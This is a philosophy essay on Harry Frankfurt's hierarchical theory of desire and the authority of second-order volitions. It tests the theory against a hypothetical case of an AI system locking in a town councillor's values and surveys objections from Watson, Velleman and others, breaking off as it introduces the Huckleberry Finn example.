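# The authority of second-order volitions: whether a wish to change one's values can override the values one has

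## Desires about desires

People have desires about their own desires. Someone who craves cigarettes may wish that the craving would go away, and someone who finds opera dull may wish that she liked it. Philosophers call these second-order desires, while economists and AI researchers more often call them meta-preferences. Hierarchical theories of desire, which in their modern form date from the early 1970s, hold that some of a person's desires represent her point of view because she has further desires about them. The main dispute over these theories is about what gives a higher-order desire its authority. In practice, the answer determines whether a wish to have better values gives anyone a reason to treat a person's present values as provisional.

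Ruth, a hypothetical member of a small town's council, values loyalty to her own community above the interests of outsiders. She votes to spend a regional flood fund on her neighbors, although she knows that families in the next valley lost more. She is glad to be loyal, and the vote doesn't trouble her. She also sincerely wishes to become wiser about what matters, though she could not say which of her convictions, if any, that wisdom would change. An AI system that has learned Ruth's values from her choices could make them permanent. It could manage the town's money according to her priorities indefinitely, and it could arrange what she reads and whom she meets so that nothing ever unsettled her. Her loyalty and her wish for wisdom are compatible today, but making the loyalty permanent would leave her no way to fulfill the wish.

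### Frankfurt's terms

Most of the vocabulary for describing Ruth comes from "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", an essay the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1971 (reprinted in the anthology *Free Will*, Watson 1982). Frankfurt wanted to know what makes a creature a person. He thought that only human beings can want to have different preferences and purposes. Having a mind and a body cannot be enough to make a creature a person, because many animals have both. Animals also want things and make choices, and a few seem to deliberate.

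Frankfurt uses "first-order desire" to mean a desire to do or not to do something. On his account, a man can want to leave his job even if he feels nothing when he thinks of leaving, doesn't know that he wants to, or sincerely believes that he wants to stay. For convenience, we can also count desires that something be the case, such as Ruth's desire that her neighbors' houses be rebuilt before winter.

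People want many things at once, and Frankfurt uses the word "will" for the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted. A will in this sense differs from an intention. Someone may firmly intend to stay sober but drink anyway because his desire for a drink is stronger than his desire for sobriety, in which case the desire for a drink was his will. Ruth feels some sympathy for the families in the next valley and would like to help them, but her will is to help her own town, because that desire moves her when she votes.

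A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be without, some first-order desire. Frankfurt distinguishes two sorts and illustrates one with a physician who treats narcotics addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving is like. The physician wants to want the drug, which means feeling an actual inclination to take it and not just the sensations of craving. Yet he has no wish to take it, so giving him a dose might satisfy none of his desires. He may even sensibly put the drug out of his own reach in case the craving comes. Frankfurt finds this kind of wish a little precious and sets it aside because it has no bearing on what the physician wants his will to be.

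The wishes that do have a bearing are what Frankfurt calls second-order volitions, which are second-order desires that a particular first-order desire be one's will. His example is a man who wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt argues that this man must already have some desire to concentrate, even if it may not be the one he ends up acting on, because he could not coherently want to be moved by a desire he did not have. The physician, by contrast, can want a craving that he lacks entirely.

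In a footnote, Frankfurt allows that there may be exceptions. A man might admire another so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves his hero, without knowing what that is. It does not follow that he already has that desire. Frankfurt does not pursue the case. Ruth's wish for wisdom seems much closer to the admirer's wish than to the worker's, and it is an open question whether it is a second-order volition at all.

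Frankfurt holds that second-order volitions distinguish persons from other agents. He calls an agent who has none a wanton. A wanton's desires move him, and he does not care which of them does. On this view, all very young children are wantons, as are all non-human animals that have desires. Adults also behave wantonly at times, when they act on desires about which they have formed no preference. A wanton may reason skillfully about how to get what he wants, but he never considers what he wants his will to be. Frankfurt concedes that it is somewhat arbitrary to withhold the word "person" from a creature that has second-order desires but no second-order volitions, and says he does so largely because it makes his points easier to state.

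He then applies the terms to three drug addicts. They share the same physiological condition, and none can resist the craving.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it by every means he can think of, but he always loses. He wants the drug, and he also wants to refrain. He has a second-order volition as well, because he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Both desires are his in the sense that he has them, but by forming the volition he makes the desire to refrain, in Frankfurt's phrase, "more truly his own", and withdraws himself from the desire for the drug. Philosophers call this identification, meaning whatever makes a desire count as the person's own and not merely as something happening in her. Frankfurt can use it to explain why the addict may be right when he says that the force driving him to the drug is not his own, even though that force is one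 of his desires.

The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires as the unwilling addict. He goes after the drug, sometimes with a good deal of planning. Whatever he does will frustrate one of the desires, but he can neither win nor lose the struggle because he has no preference about which desire should prevail.

The willing addict wants to be moved by his craving for the drug, and would take steps to renew it if it began to fade. On Frankfurt's account, his will is not free, because freedom of the will means being free to have the will one wants, and he would take the drug even if he did not want to want it. But he still takes it freely. His desire for the drug is effective both because he is addicted and because he wants it to be, so he has made this will his own and may be morally responsible for what he does.

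Ruth is a little like the willing addict, in that she is content for her loyalty to move her. But she also wants to become wiser, and so to have better judgment than the judgment with which she approves of that loyalty. None of the three addicts is in that position. Frankfurt thinks that a severe enough conflict among a person's second-order desires can leave her a helpless bystander to her own conduct, but Ruth votes without hesitation.

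### What "authority" can mean

The claim that the unwilling addict's volition has an authority his craving lacks could mean several different things, each of which needs its own defense.

One claim is that a second-order volition has agential authority, meaning that it speaks for the agent, so that when it guides what she does she governs herself. The term is prominent in the work of Michael Bratman, a philosopher best known for his theory of intentions and plans. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Metapsychology's review of Bratman's book of that name, explains that people identify with only some of their thoughts and actions, and that these are the ones with agential authority. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) uses the related notion of a practical standpoint. A person governs herself at a given time when her standpoint guides her thought and action,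 and the standpoint must be coherent enough for there to be a clear answer to where she stands. Bratman wants to explain all this without imagining a small person inside the head who is in control. An inquiry into agential authority is therefore an inquiry into how a mind is organized, and it can succeed completely without establishing what the person ought to do.

Normative authority is the standing of an attitude to settle or change what an agent has reason to do. Frankfurt acknowledges that second-order volitions promise little such authority. He describes them as evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and says that a person may form them capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. Even if the willing addict formed his that way, the craving would be no less his own on Frankfurt's account. The addict's sister could grant all of that and still tell him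 that he has every reason to stop.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) draws a similar distinction. An agent deciding what to do has to treat her own judgment as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should take somebody else's advice, because nobody else can initiate her actions. Following that judgment may still be unwise. The entry calls theories "coherentist" if they hold that a person governs herself when her motives fit her own point of view, and Frankfurt's is one of them. On a strict version, it does not matter how she came by that point of view, or whether it is rational or well informed. This is a reasonable view of self-government, but it would be hard to believe as a theory of what people have reason to do.

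Richer theories of self-government can run into the same trouble. Bratman replaces second-order desires with policies, which are general commitments about how much weight to give various considerations when deliberating. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Structures of Agency*, a review of a collection of his essays, raises the case of a parent who believes that the welfare of two other children is worth more than her own child's, but who values her own child's welfare more. The reviewer thinks she can be rational in this. On Bratman's view, she values her child's welfare more by having a policy of giving it extra weight, and the reviewer cannot see why that policy isn't irrational given what she believes. Even if the policy fully represents where she stands, it might not settle what she has reason to do. Ruth's vote on the flood fund raises the same difficulty if she believes that the losses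 in the next valley matter more.

An attitude can also affect what a person has reason to do even when she does not identify with it. The unwilling addict disowns his craving, but ignoring it will make him wretched for days, which gives him some reason to accept a substitute drug.

So far, the only person who has had to act on these attitudes is the one who has them. The AI system is not Ruth, so the relevant notion for it is authority for others, which is the standing of a person's attitude to give someone else, or an AI system, reason to act on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who declares some part of her life to be her own affair denies that anyone else may exercise power over it without her authorization. Such claims protect foolish decisions as well as sensible ones. A surgeon should respect a competent patient's refusal of an operation even if the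 patient has most reason to have it. The refusal binds the surgeon but doesn't settle what the patient has reason to do. In other cases, a desire can represent what someone truly wants without obliging anyone else to act on it. A man may wholeheartedly want to become an early riser, but this gives his neighbors no duty to wake him at five.

It may also matter whether the person has told anyone about the wish. *Theoretical Anarchism* quotes the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall, who holds that requests, demands, promises, acts of consent and the like can create reasons that exist only because one person has addressed another. A wish by itself addresses nobody. Suppose Frankfurt's physician asks a nurse to keep the drug cabinet locked against him, then three days later, in the grip of the craving he wanted, asks her for the key. She can rank the two requests because he told her in advance which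 of them he would stand by. If he had kept his plan to himself, the request for the key would be the only one she had. An AI system that guesses at Ruth's wish for wisdom from the books she borrows is more like the nurse who was never told the plan.

A theory of second-order desires can therefore be right about one kind of authority and wrong about another, or not address it at all. Showing that Ruth's wish to become wiser represents her own point of view does not show that she has more reason to pursue it than to stay as she is, let alone that a machine must accommodate it.

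### If there are no moral facts to find

Moral anti-realism and value lock-in explain why so much might depend on a wish like Ruth's. Moral anti-realism is the view that no moral facts hold independently of what people value. *Moral Motivation*, a post on the philosophy blog Fake Noûs, sets out a familiar argument for it. The first premise is that a person has reason to do something only insofar as it raises her chances of getting what she already wants. The others are that beliefs about objective facts do not guarantee any wants, while sincere moral attitudes do bring reasons for action. If these premises hold, moral attitudes are not beliefs about objective facts. Opponents are most likely to resist the first premise. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values shapes the future and nobody can realistically revise it any longer. If the AI system ran Ruth's town on her priorities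 indefinitely and blocked every later change, it would produce lock-in on a small scale. It would be worse if something similar happened to a whole society.

A moral realist can easily object to lock-in. Ruth may be mistaken about what she owes to outsiders, much as people were once mistaken about the age of the earth, and a system that froze her values would freeze the mistake. Anti-realists cannot make that objection, but they can point out that Ruth may have her ordinary facts wrong, for instance about how badly the flood hit the next valley, and that the people who live there have wants of their own. But if she has the facts right, her loyalty survives them, and the system would fix only her own outlook, the only reason left to keep that outlook open is that she wants to be able to change. The argument then depends mostly on her second-order desire to come to have better values than her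 present ones. If reasons come from what people already want, this desire and her loyalty both give her reasons, and nothing in that premise ranks one above the other.

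## Frankfurt: authority from commitment

If either Ruth's wish for wisdom or her loyalty outranks the other, something besides wanting must determine which. Frankfurt proposes that the person determines this herself, by committing herself to one of her desires. He spent more than thirty years working out what this commitment consists in, and he changed his answer several times in response to objections.

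### What a volition adds

The best argument for the proposal comes from comparing the unwilling addict with the wanton addict. They can have the same first-order desires and the same record of taking the drug, yet only the unwilling addict loses anything when he acts on the craving. Frankfurt writes in the 1971 essay that the wanton has no identity apart from his first-order desires. The relevant difference between the two men is the unwilling addict's second-order volition, so that volition seems to put him on one side of the conflict.

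A desire does not count as what a person really wants just because it is his strongest. If it did, the unwilling addict would get what he really wanted every time he gave in, and neither he nor his family would describe it that way. A desire's origin does not seem to give it this authority either. In his two Stanford lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) argues this against Aristotle, who held that people are responsible for their characters insofar as their own voluntary actions helped to form them. Frankfurt thinks that a person becomes responsible for his character by taking responsibility for it, which he does by identifying with some of his dispositions, whether or not he caused them. One man may have his father's temper, and another may have cultivated his own because it frightened people. Either can now renounce his temper and struggle conscientiously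 to keep it from affecting what he does. If it still breaks out, it does so against his will, although the second man remains responsible for having acquired it.

It is less clear what it means to withdraw from a desire one still has. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, discusses Frankfurt's example of a man who wants to compliment an acquaintance on an achievement but also notices a jealous desire to injure him. By identifying with the generous desire, the man makes the jealous one external to himself. Peeters asks whose desire it then is. Frankfurt allows that a disowned desire still occurs in the person, and compares it to a spasm. A spasm in a man's arm is a movement of his body that he did not make, and an obsessional thought that the sun is about to explode can occur in his mind without being what he thinks about the sun.

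Peeters suspects that the man in this example may side with his generous desire because he wants to look decent, to others and to himself. In that case, we learn from his volition what kind of person he would like to be, but perhaps little about what kind of person he is. This is a problem even for the modest claim that a volition has agential authority.

A footnote in the 1971 essay limits the claim further. Frankfurt says there that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, that these volitions need not express a moral view, and that nothing essential restricts the kind of basis, if any, on which people form them. Suppose a slightly greedy man reads a novel about a ruthless financier during a train ride, and by the end of the ride wants greed to motivate him. On Frankfurt's account, his greed is now more truly his own than his generosity. That may fairly describe which side he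 has taken, but it would be strange to conclude that he now has more reason to be greedy, or that his wife should help him become so.

The footnote also shows that Frankfurt does not require second-order volitions to come from careful reflection, though some do. Their authority over first-order desires therefore can't rest on their being carefully considered while first-order desires just turn up. It has to come from the commitment itself.

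### The regress

If a commitment needs no basis, Frankfurt's theory must explain what makes it the person's own. The regress objection is meant to show that the theory can never do so.

1. Having a desire is not enough to make it speak for a person. The unwilling addict has his craving, and it does not speak for him.
2. A desire speaks for a person when she has a volition of the next order in its favor.
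3. That volition is itself only a desire she has, so it does not yet speak for her either.
4. It therefore needs the backing of a volition one order higher, which needs backing in turn, and so on without end.

Suppose that the unwilling addict wants to be moved by his desire to refrain only because his grandmother frightened him about drugs when he was six, and that he would sometimes like to be rid of her influence. Why does this volition have an authority that his craving lacks? If the answer is that he wants to have the volition, the same question applies to that third-order desire. Wherever we stop, the highest desire is unendorsed. But if an unendorsed desire can have authority at that level, it is hard to see why one couldn't have it at the lowest level, where the craving would be as good a candidate as any.

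Frankfurt noticed the series in 1971. He thought that it had no theoretical limit, and that nothing except common sense and "a saving fatigue" keeps a person from refusing to identify with any desire until he has formed another one about it. Someone who actually did this would destroy himself as a person. Watson turned the point into an objection, in "Free Agency" (1975), by asking whether someone could be a wanton about his own second-order volitions. Such a person would have preferences about his will without caring which of those preferences prevailed. (Watson also argues that higher-order desires merely add contenders to the conflict.)

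Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, treats the wantonness problem and the regress as separate but closely connected. The wantonness problem is that a person may just happen to have a second-order volition, and the regress is that going up a level to fix this never ends. The wantonness problem seems more basic, because it would remain even if people could have infinitely many desires.

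An endless series of desires that a person merely happens to have would give her no more authority than a single one, because no desire in the series would have any authority to pass to the ones below it. Peeters asks why we shouldn't accept the endless series, as some philosophers accept endless chains of justification for beliefs, and answers that anyone who kept moving up to higher-order desires would lose her sense of what she wants. This is a practical problem, and less fundamental than the lack of authority.

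### A commitment that "resounds"

Frankfurt replied in 1971 that the series can end without an arbitrary cut if the person commits himself firmly to a particular first-order desire. In Frankfurt's word, such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. His example is a man who wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. Someone asks him whether he wants to want this. He has never considered it, but that does not make him indifferent. He can properly answer that the question doesn't arise, because in committing himself he has decided that there is nothing further to ask. Frankfurt thinks it matters relatively little whether we say that the commitment implicitly generates an endless series of confirming desires or that it removes the point of asking about them.

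The choice matters more than Frankfurt allows. If the commitment generates the confirming desires, they cannot support it, just as a witness cannot corroborate his own testimony by repeating it. If the commitment instead makes the questions pointless, we still need to know how.

Watson argues that the reply is either lame or an admission that higher-order volitions are not fundamental. If a decisive commitment is only a refusal to appeal to still higher-order desires, stopping there is arbitrary. If it is something more, that further element explains the volition's authority, and a person could presumably commit himself directly to a course of action without forming any desire about his desires.

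The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, objects that nobody can decide whether any questions remain. A discerning observer will still have questions about an unresolved matter, whatever the person has decided. If he stops evaluating himself because he lacks the stamina or interest to continue, the desires he stopped at do not gain authority from that.

Frankfurt has part of an answer to Piper. A man's decision to stand behind his desire to work can help make it true that he does, whereas an engineer's decision that a bridge will hold has no effect on whether it does. But the man's decisiveness has no bearing on whether he has good reason to put work first while his marriage fails, which may be what the observer is asking. Piper's objection is therefore strongest against a claim to normative authority. Watson's also applies to agential authority, because Frankfurt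 still has to distinguish commitment from fatigue. A gambler who declares at four in the morning that the subject of his gambling is closed may not know whether commitment or fatigue has stopped him.

### Checking a sum

Frankfurt tried to draw that distinction in his 1987 essay "Identification and Wholeheartedness". Peeters recounts that Frankfurt admitted his earlier account was "terribly obscure" but denied that a decisive commitment was merely an arbitrary refusal to continue. According to Rostbøll, he also conceded that a desire does not get its authority just from being of a higher order. The person must also want to be determined by that higher-order volition.

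Frankfurt's new model is a person who adds up a column of figures and then checks the total. She could keep checking, and no rule of arithmetic determines when she has checked enough. If she stops for an unrelated reason, such as lunch, her stopping gives her no reason to trust the answer. But she may stop because she believes without reservation that any further accurate check would give the same total. Frankfurt now says that a commitment resounds endlessly only in the sense that the person can expect further accurate reviews to confirm it. A commitment is decisive if she makes it believing that no further accurate inquiry would require her to change her mind. Ending a series of evaluations at a point where she finds no conflict or doubt is not arbitrary.

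Frankfurt calls this point a decision, and observes that the root meaning of "decide" is to cut off. He thinks that by deciding on a desire a person makes it fully his own and to that extent "constitutes himself". The person can take responsibility only for characteristics he has, so he cannot give himself whatever character he likes.

The arithmetic analogy distinguishes commitment from fatigue, which the 1971 account did not, but it helps much less with people in conflict. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that the person checking a sum judges that she will find no further conflict, while someone torn between desires has to embrace one of them. A column of figures has a total whether or not anyone adds it up, so a check can be accurate or inaccurate. It is hard to say what would make a check of the addict's volition accurate. If there is already a fact about what he really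 wants, he only reports it by deciding, but if his decision creates the fact, he had nothing to check beforehand.

A defender could say that the addict should check his volition against his other attitudes. He might imagine a year without the drug and notice whether he has misgivings. This is a sensible test, and he could carry it out more or less accurately. But then the absence of misgivings would justify him in stopping, and his decision would add little.

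On Frankfurt's model, a person can also be decisive and wrong. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, quotes a passage in which Frankfurt considers someone whose wholehearted commitment rests on expectations that could prove false. Frankfurt says this person takes a risk that may be justified. This seems right, since few people would ever marry if they first had to rule out error. But it means that a commitment can be non-arbitrary on Frankfurt's terms even though a better-informed person would never have made it.

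According to Rostbøll, Frankfurt stopped treating identification as a kind of decision because of an objection Rostbøll credits to Bratman, that a person can make a decision with which he does not identify. For example, a young woman whose father has talked to her about ambition since she was small might decide that ambition should motivate her, yet recognize his phrases in her own head as she decides, and not identify with the decision. If she needs a second decision to identify with the first, the regress returns, with decisions in place of desires.

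### Having no interest in change

Frankfurt's next answer, in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), was satisfaction. He describes it as a state of a person's whole psychic system, which consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". A person who is satisfied with a desire has no interest in making changes. She need not believe anything about the desire, approve of it, intend to keep it or do anything else.

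Satisfaction stops the regress because it requires only that something be absent, not that the person have a further attitude. If being satisfied with a desire required another attitude, such as judging the desire good enough, we could ask whether the person was satisfied with that attitude, and the regress would begin again. Frankfurt still keeps the hierarchy of desires. To identify with a first-order desire, a person must have a higher-order desire that endorses it and be satisfied with that higher-order desire.

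Peeters illustrates this with Sharon, who smoked marijuana, became addicted and has recovered. She has a higher-order desire not to be moved by any craving for it. If she is satisfied with that desire, she never questions it, even on nights when smoking might have helped her sleep. She doesn't need further desires to confirm it. She may not think her condition is the best possible, and Frankfurt says that a satisfied person could still accept a change, which will matter for wishes like Ruth's.

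The idea also lets Frankfurt explain wholeheartedness, his name for the opposite of ambivalence. An ambivalent person has conflicting higher-order volitions and cannot settle on any of them, so there is no truth about where he stands. A wholehearted person is fully satisfied that certain attitudes, rather than others that inherently conflict with them, should help determine how she thinks, feels and behaves. She may still have a conflicting desire, as Sharon might, as long as she is not divided about which side she is on.

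David Velleman argues that this cure for ambivalence can do more harm than the ambivalence itself. His example, which Peeters discusses, is Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. Velleman thinks the man became ill because he acknowledged only the love and pushed the hatred away, not because he was ambivalent. The two feelings therefore never mixed and went on pulling him in opposite directions. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire in the unconscious, while a person who identifies with one desire against another does not hide the rejected desire from himself. That is a fair distinction, but Frankfurt does not keep to it. In his Stanford lectures, he compares the rejection of an unacceptable desire to an immune response, which may start without the person's awareness and which puts up "barriers of repression and inhibition". At least some of the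 rejection he has in mind is therefore the kind that Velleman worries about.

Another difficulty is that a person can lack any inclination to change for reasons that do her no credit. Take a man of sixty who once wanted to be braver about his work. He applied for other posts, failed to get them and eventually stopped minding, and he now has no wish to change. Frankfurt would still count the man's attitudes as his own. He says in the lectures that we may accept our attitudes with approval or "in weary resignation", and that in both cases they become authentic expressions of ourselves. This is defensible as an account of where the man stands, because it would be condescending to insist that his ambitious self at thirty is still the real one. But it does not show that he was right to give up, and if his old hopes revived, where he stands would, on Frankfurt's account, simply change with them.

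Depression is harder for Frankfurt's account to accommodate. Velleman argues that satisfaction of this kind can result from a lack of will caused by a psychic force that we usually regard as pathological or alien. Many depressed people desperately want to feel different, so they are not satisfied in Frankfurt's sense. But a woman might decide at twenty that duty to the family business should move her, and later become so depressed that nothing seems worth the trouble of changing. She still has the endorsing desire and no inclination to revise it, so she seems wholehearted on Frankfurt's definition, even though the illness may have taken away her capacity to object.

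Frankfurt comes closest to an answer when he adds that the absence of any inclination to change must be reflective, and not "wantonly unselfconscious". The natural reading is that the person's lack of restlessness must come from some awareness of her own condition. This requirement deals well enough with plain inattention. If a man has never noticed that contempt affects the way he talks to his students, his failure to do anything about it is not satisfaction. But the requirement does not deal with the depressed woman, who has examined her condition, may understand it exactly, and still has no wish to change it.

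The condition is also hard to reconcile with what Frankfurt says elsewhere. Peeters objects that an absence cannot be reflective by itself, since Frankfurt had claimed that only a hierarchy of attitudes provides adequately for reflexivity. If the person has to form higher-order attitudes about her condition, she is doing something after all, and we can ask about those attitudes too. In the Stanford lectures, by contrast, Frankfurt calls identification with the contents of one's own mind "the default condition", which comes about so effortlessly that people generally fail to notice it. He adds that higher-order responses need not be thoughtful or entirely overt. On this view a person identifies with most of her attitudes because she has never resisted them, which makes it hard to say why the contemptuous teacher does not identify with his contempt.

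Rostbøll concludes that Frankfurt has escaped the regress by describing a free person in terms very close to his description of a wanton, since neither is trying to change anything. Frankfurt could reply that the satisfied person has higher-order desires and is at peace with them, whereas the wanton has none. This reply works for Sharon, whose recovery gave her firm views about her craving, but less well for people who inherited their higher-order desires from their upbringing and have never thought about them. Rostbøll thinks that we also need to know how the person came to be satisfied, including whether she could have ended up otherwise. Frankfurt rejects this requirement, as his argument against Aristotle would suggest, because he thinks that what counts is a person's present effort to manage herself, not how she came to be the way she is.

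Peeters raises two further complaints. The first is that identification demands constant self-inspection, to the point of obsessive self-control. Frankfurt can answer this fairly easily, because even in 1971 he observed that some people are kind when they want to be kind, without forethought or effort, and he counted them as enjoying freedom of the will. The second complaint is that satisfaction is passive, although Frankfurt insists that the core of autonomy is being active in one's motives and choices. In the lectures, Frankfurt says that once we accept an attitude, its force becomes our force, so we are active when it moves us. This helps if acceptance is something a person does. But if she can accept an attitude by never resisting it, as the talk of a default condition suggests, Frankfurt has only relabeled her passivity.

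### What a person cannot help caring about

A person's satisfaction can show that she has stopped struggling, but not what she would struggle for. In his later work, Frankfurt looks for authority in what people care about and love. Moran's review, *Harry Frankfurt, The Reasons of Love*, describes the 2004 book as a late synthesis of nearly all Frankfurt's major themes. In his Stanford lectures of the same year, Frankfurt says explicitly that reason and love both have normative authority, but that reason gets its authority from love. He understands love as consisting of such things as desires, intentions and commitments. On his view, love therefore belongs to the will, and so the will is the ultimate source of practical normative authority.

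This is a much bolder claim than anything in the 1971 essay, where second-order volitions were preferences that needed no particular basis. Frankfurt now wants to explain what gives people reasons. He denies that merely having a desire gives a person any reason to satisfy it, even a weak one. It gives the person only the problem of whether to identify with it. Frankfurt imagines suddenly feeling a desire to kill his beloved son, which he could satisfy by firing a pistol at the boy. He thinks he would have no reason at all to fire, because killing his son is not among his goals. It would be preposterous, he thinks, to say that he had a slight reason to fire that was outweighed by his reasons for keeping his son alive. Rain does give him a reason to carry an umbrella, because he accepts staying dry as a goal.

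Frankfurt can answer the apparent counterexample of the unwilling addict, who has reason to accept a substitute drug that would quiet a craving he disowns. Frankfurt can trace this reason to the addict's wish to avoid several wretched days, which he does not disown. The example of the son is less decisive than it looks, because anyone who believes that some things are worth wanting and others are not can say that killing the boy would be terrible and that the father therefore has no reason to fire. Such a person would say the same even if the father wholeheartedly wanted to kill him, but Frankfurt could not.

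Frankfurt thinks caring does not have to rest on reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* quote him as saying that something's importance to a person may be "a brute fact", not derived from any assessment. He suspects that if he somehow concluded it was undesirable to seek his children's well-being, he would go on loving them and caring about it anyway. This would not mean he had become alienated from his love. He also describes a mother who puts her need for a relationship above what is best by a standard she had accepted. She may be glad to do so, and may now refuse to treat that standard as decisive.

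Frankfurt calls what such people experience "volitional necessity", meaning that they cannot bring themselves to will anything else. According to the encyclopedia, he regards this as compatible with governing oneself, and even as the best indication of where a person stands. *Book review*, a summary of Frankfurt's collection *The Importance of What We Care About*, describes the negative version, in which a person may find some actions unthinkable because of something integral to her nature, whatever her principles permit in theory. For example, a son who works out that he could save money by abandoning his sick father may find that he cannot do it, and so learn something about himself that he had not considered in his calculations.

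The unwilling addict cannot help himself either, so inability alone cannot give caring its authority. The addict fights the craving that defeats him, while the son does not wish he were able to leave. To draw this distinction, Frankfurt still needs people to have attitudes toward their own motives. In the lectures, he therefore treats the capacity to stand back from one's own mind as the foundation of caring and of practical reason.

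Even so, the hierarchy matters much less than it did in 1971, when a desire got its special standing from a volition one level up. On the later view, a person's love for his children has authority because he cannot help caring about them and does not resist caring. He may never have formed a volition in favor of this love, and if he tried to form one against it he would probably fail. Reflection lets him discover what he loves and disown what he cannot accept, but it does not give the love its authority. A higher-order wish might also be something he cannot help caring about, but its standing would then come from his caring, and a first-order attachment could have the same standing for the same reason.

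This could reverse the ranking that the early theory seemed to imply in a case like Ruth's. Suppose she finds it unthinkable to abandon her neighbors, while her wish to become wiser is sincere but so mild that she might drop it after a busy winter. The later Frankfurt would have to say that her loyalty shows where she stands better than her wish does. He would say the opposite if she could no more give up on becoming wiser than he could stop loving his children. Helm, in *Freedom of the Heart*, argues that philosophical accounts of freedom typically miss the freedom to change what one cares about, which he thinks is central to being a person. The omission is easy to see in Frankfurt's later theory, because a person's attachments have more authority the firmer they are, and a wish to revise them is judged by the same standard.

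## The case that higher-order desires have no special standing

Some of Frankfurt's critics think a desire's order should never have given it any authority, even in his early theory. Watson raised this objection within a few lines of the regress objection, and the two are easy to confuse, but solving the regress would not answer the objection about order.

If human beings could not form desires above the second order, the regress could not begin. The unwilling addict would have a desire for the drug, a desire to refrain, and one volition in favor of refraining, with nothing above it to ask about. But we could still ask why the volition should prevail over the craving, since its place at the top of the series indicates only what it is about. Peeters treats this as a separate problem and quotes another critic's complaint that Frankfurt shows "glaring favouritism" toward the higher parts of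 the soul.

One attitude can be about another without having any authority over it. A man may believe that his son is honest, and also believe that he thinks so only out of fondness. The second belief is no more likely to be true just because it is about the first, and he may be a better judge of his son than of himself.

Watson argues that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". A woman might want both to stay late at work and to go home. If she also wants her desire to stay at work to be the one that moves her, she has three desires. If on Sundays she wants her desire to go home to move her instead, she has four. We know more about her, but we still have no reason to say that one of these desires should prevail.

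A first-order desire can be stronger than a second-order volition, as a craving often is. It can also be more carefully considered, or more of a person's life can depend on it, so none of these advantages gives second-order volitions special authority. A man may have spent years thinking about whether he wants children, and only a minute deciding that he would like to want them less. For the hierarchical theory to hold, a desire's order has to matter in itself, and nobody has yet explained why it should.

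The theory is appealing partly because second-order volitions usually agree with what people seem to want most. Watson can explain this agreement without giving the volitions any authority. He thinks that people deciding what to do generally ask which action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they would like to be effective. The reasons that lead someone to conclude that an action is best also give her reason to want her desire to do it to prevail. For example, a nurse who decides that she should report a colleague's mistake will also want her desire to report it to prevail over her desire to be liked. The desire to report it already had a special status, which her volition did not confer.

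In *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, Whittingham also argues that theories that privilege one part of a person never explain how that part has authority over the rest. She compares a person to a country. A government and its citizens are different people, so we can describe how one controls the other. When someone governs herself, the governor and the governed are the same individual, and calling one part of her the government doesn't explain how it governs. Whittingham applies this objection to Watson's own theory too, which replaces higher-order desires with a person's values.

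### Ideals from other people

The objection would matter less if higher-order desires were a reliable sign of what is a person's own. Thalberg (1978), in *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action*, observes that people usually act more freely when they act on a desire than they would without it. He then asks why this seems false when the desire came from childhood conditioning, brainwashing or neurosis. We can ask the same question about desires of any order.

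A man whose parents treated rest as laziness discovers at forty that he loves to spend Sundays fishing, and he wishes that he didn't. Nobody taught him to like fishing, but his wish to stop liking it repeats what his father told him throughout his childhood. On Frankfurt's early theory, his second-order volition makes the desire to work more truly his own than the desire to fish, which seems backward.

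Watson helps to explain why such wishes seem to be a person's own. He describes people who are reluctant to leave their families, or who shrink from divorce, only because of their upbringing. They may see no justification for these attitudes, but they express them in the language of values ("divorce is wicked") and feel guilty when they act against them, so the attitudes resemble judgments more than appetites. In Freud's terms, a person can be as estranged from the demands of the super-ego as from those of the id. Watson's examples are aversions to doing something, but people can just as easily feel guilty about wanting something, as the man who fishes does. The feminist philosopher Marilyn Friedman developed a similar worry in "Autonomy and the Split-Level Self" (1986), since a woman's ideal of how she ought to feel may be the part of her that convention shaped most.

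Someone can also have strong self-control and still be inauthentic. *Identification and Identity* (Velleman 2001) discusses what the psychoanalyst D. W. Winnicott called a False Self. A person with this condition laughs at what he thinks he is supposed to find funny and shows concern for what he thinks he is supposed to care about. Velleman thinks that he lacks authenticity but has, if anything, too much self-control. Frankfurt could fairly respond that this person has not endorsed the wish to please that drives him, and may not even be aware of it. The man who fishes is a harder case for Frankfurt because he knows about his wish and endorses it.

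These examples do not show that lower-order desires are generally the authentic ones. Parents also pass on tastes, ambitions and prejudices, which need not involve a desire about a desire. Higher-order desires may be somewhat more open to other people's influence, because forming one usually takes some idea of what sort of person to be, and we get most of those ideas from others. Thirst does not have to be taught, but that alone does not make it authentic. We can conclude at most that a desire's order is a poor guide to whether it is the person's own, which is enough for the objection.

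### Huckleberry Finn

The best-known example in this debate comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a boy from a slaveholding town in Missouri, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to robbing Jim's owner, a woman who never did Huck any harm. His conscience torments him until he sets out in a canoe to turn Jim in. When he meets two men looking for runaways, he finds he can't do it. He leads them to think the man on the raft is his father and has smallpox, and they hurry away. Afterward he blames himself for being weak.

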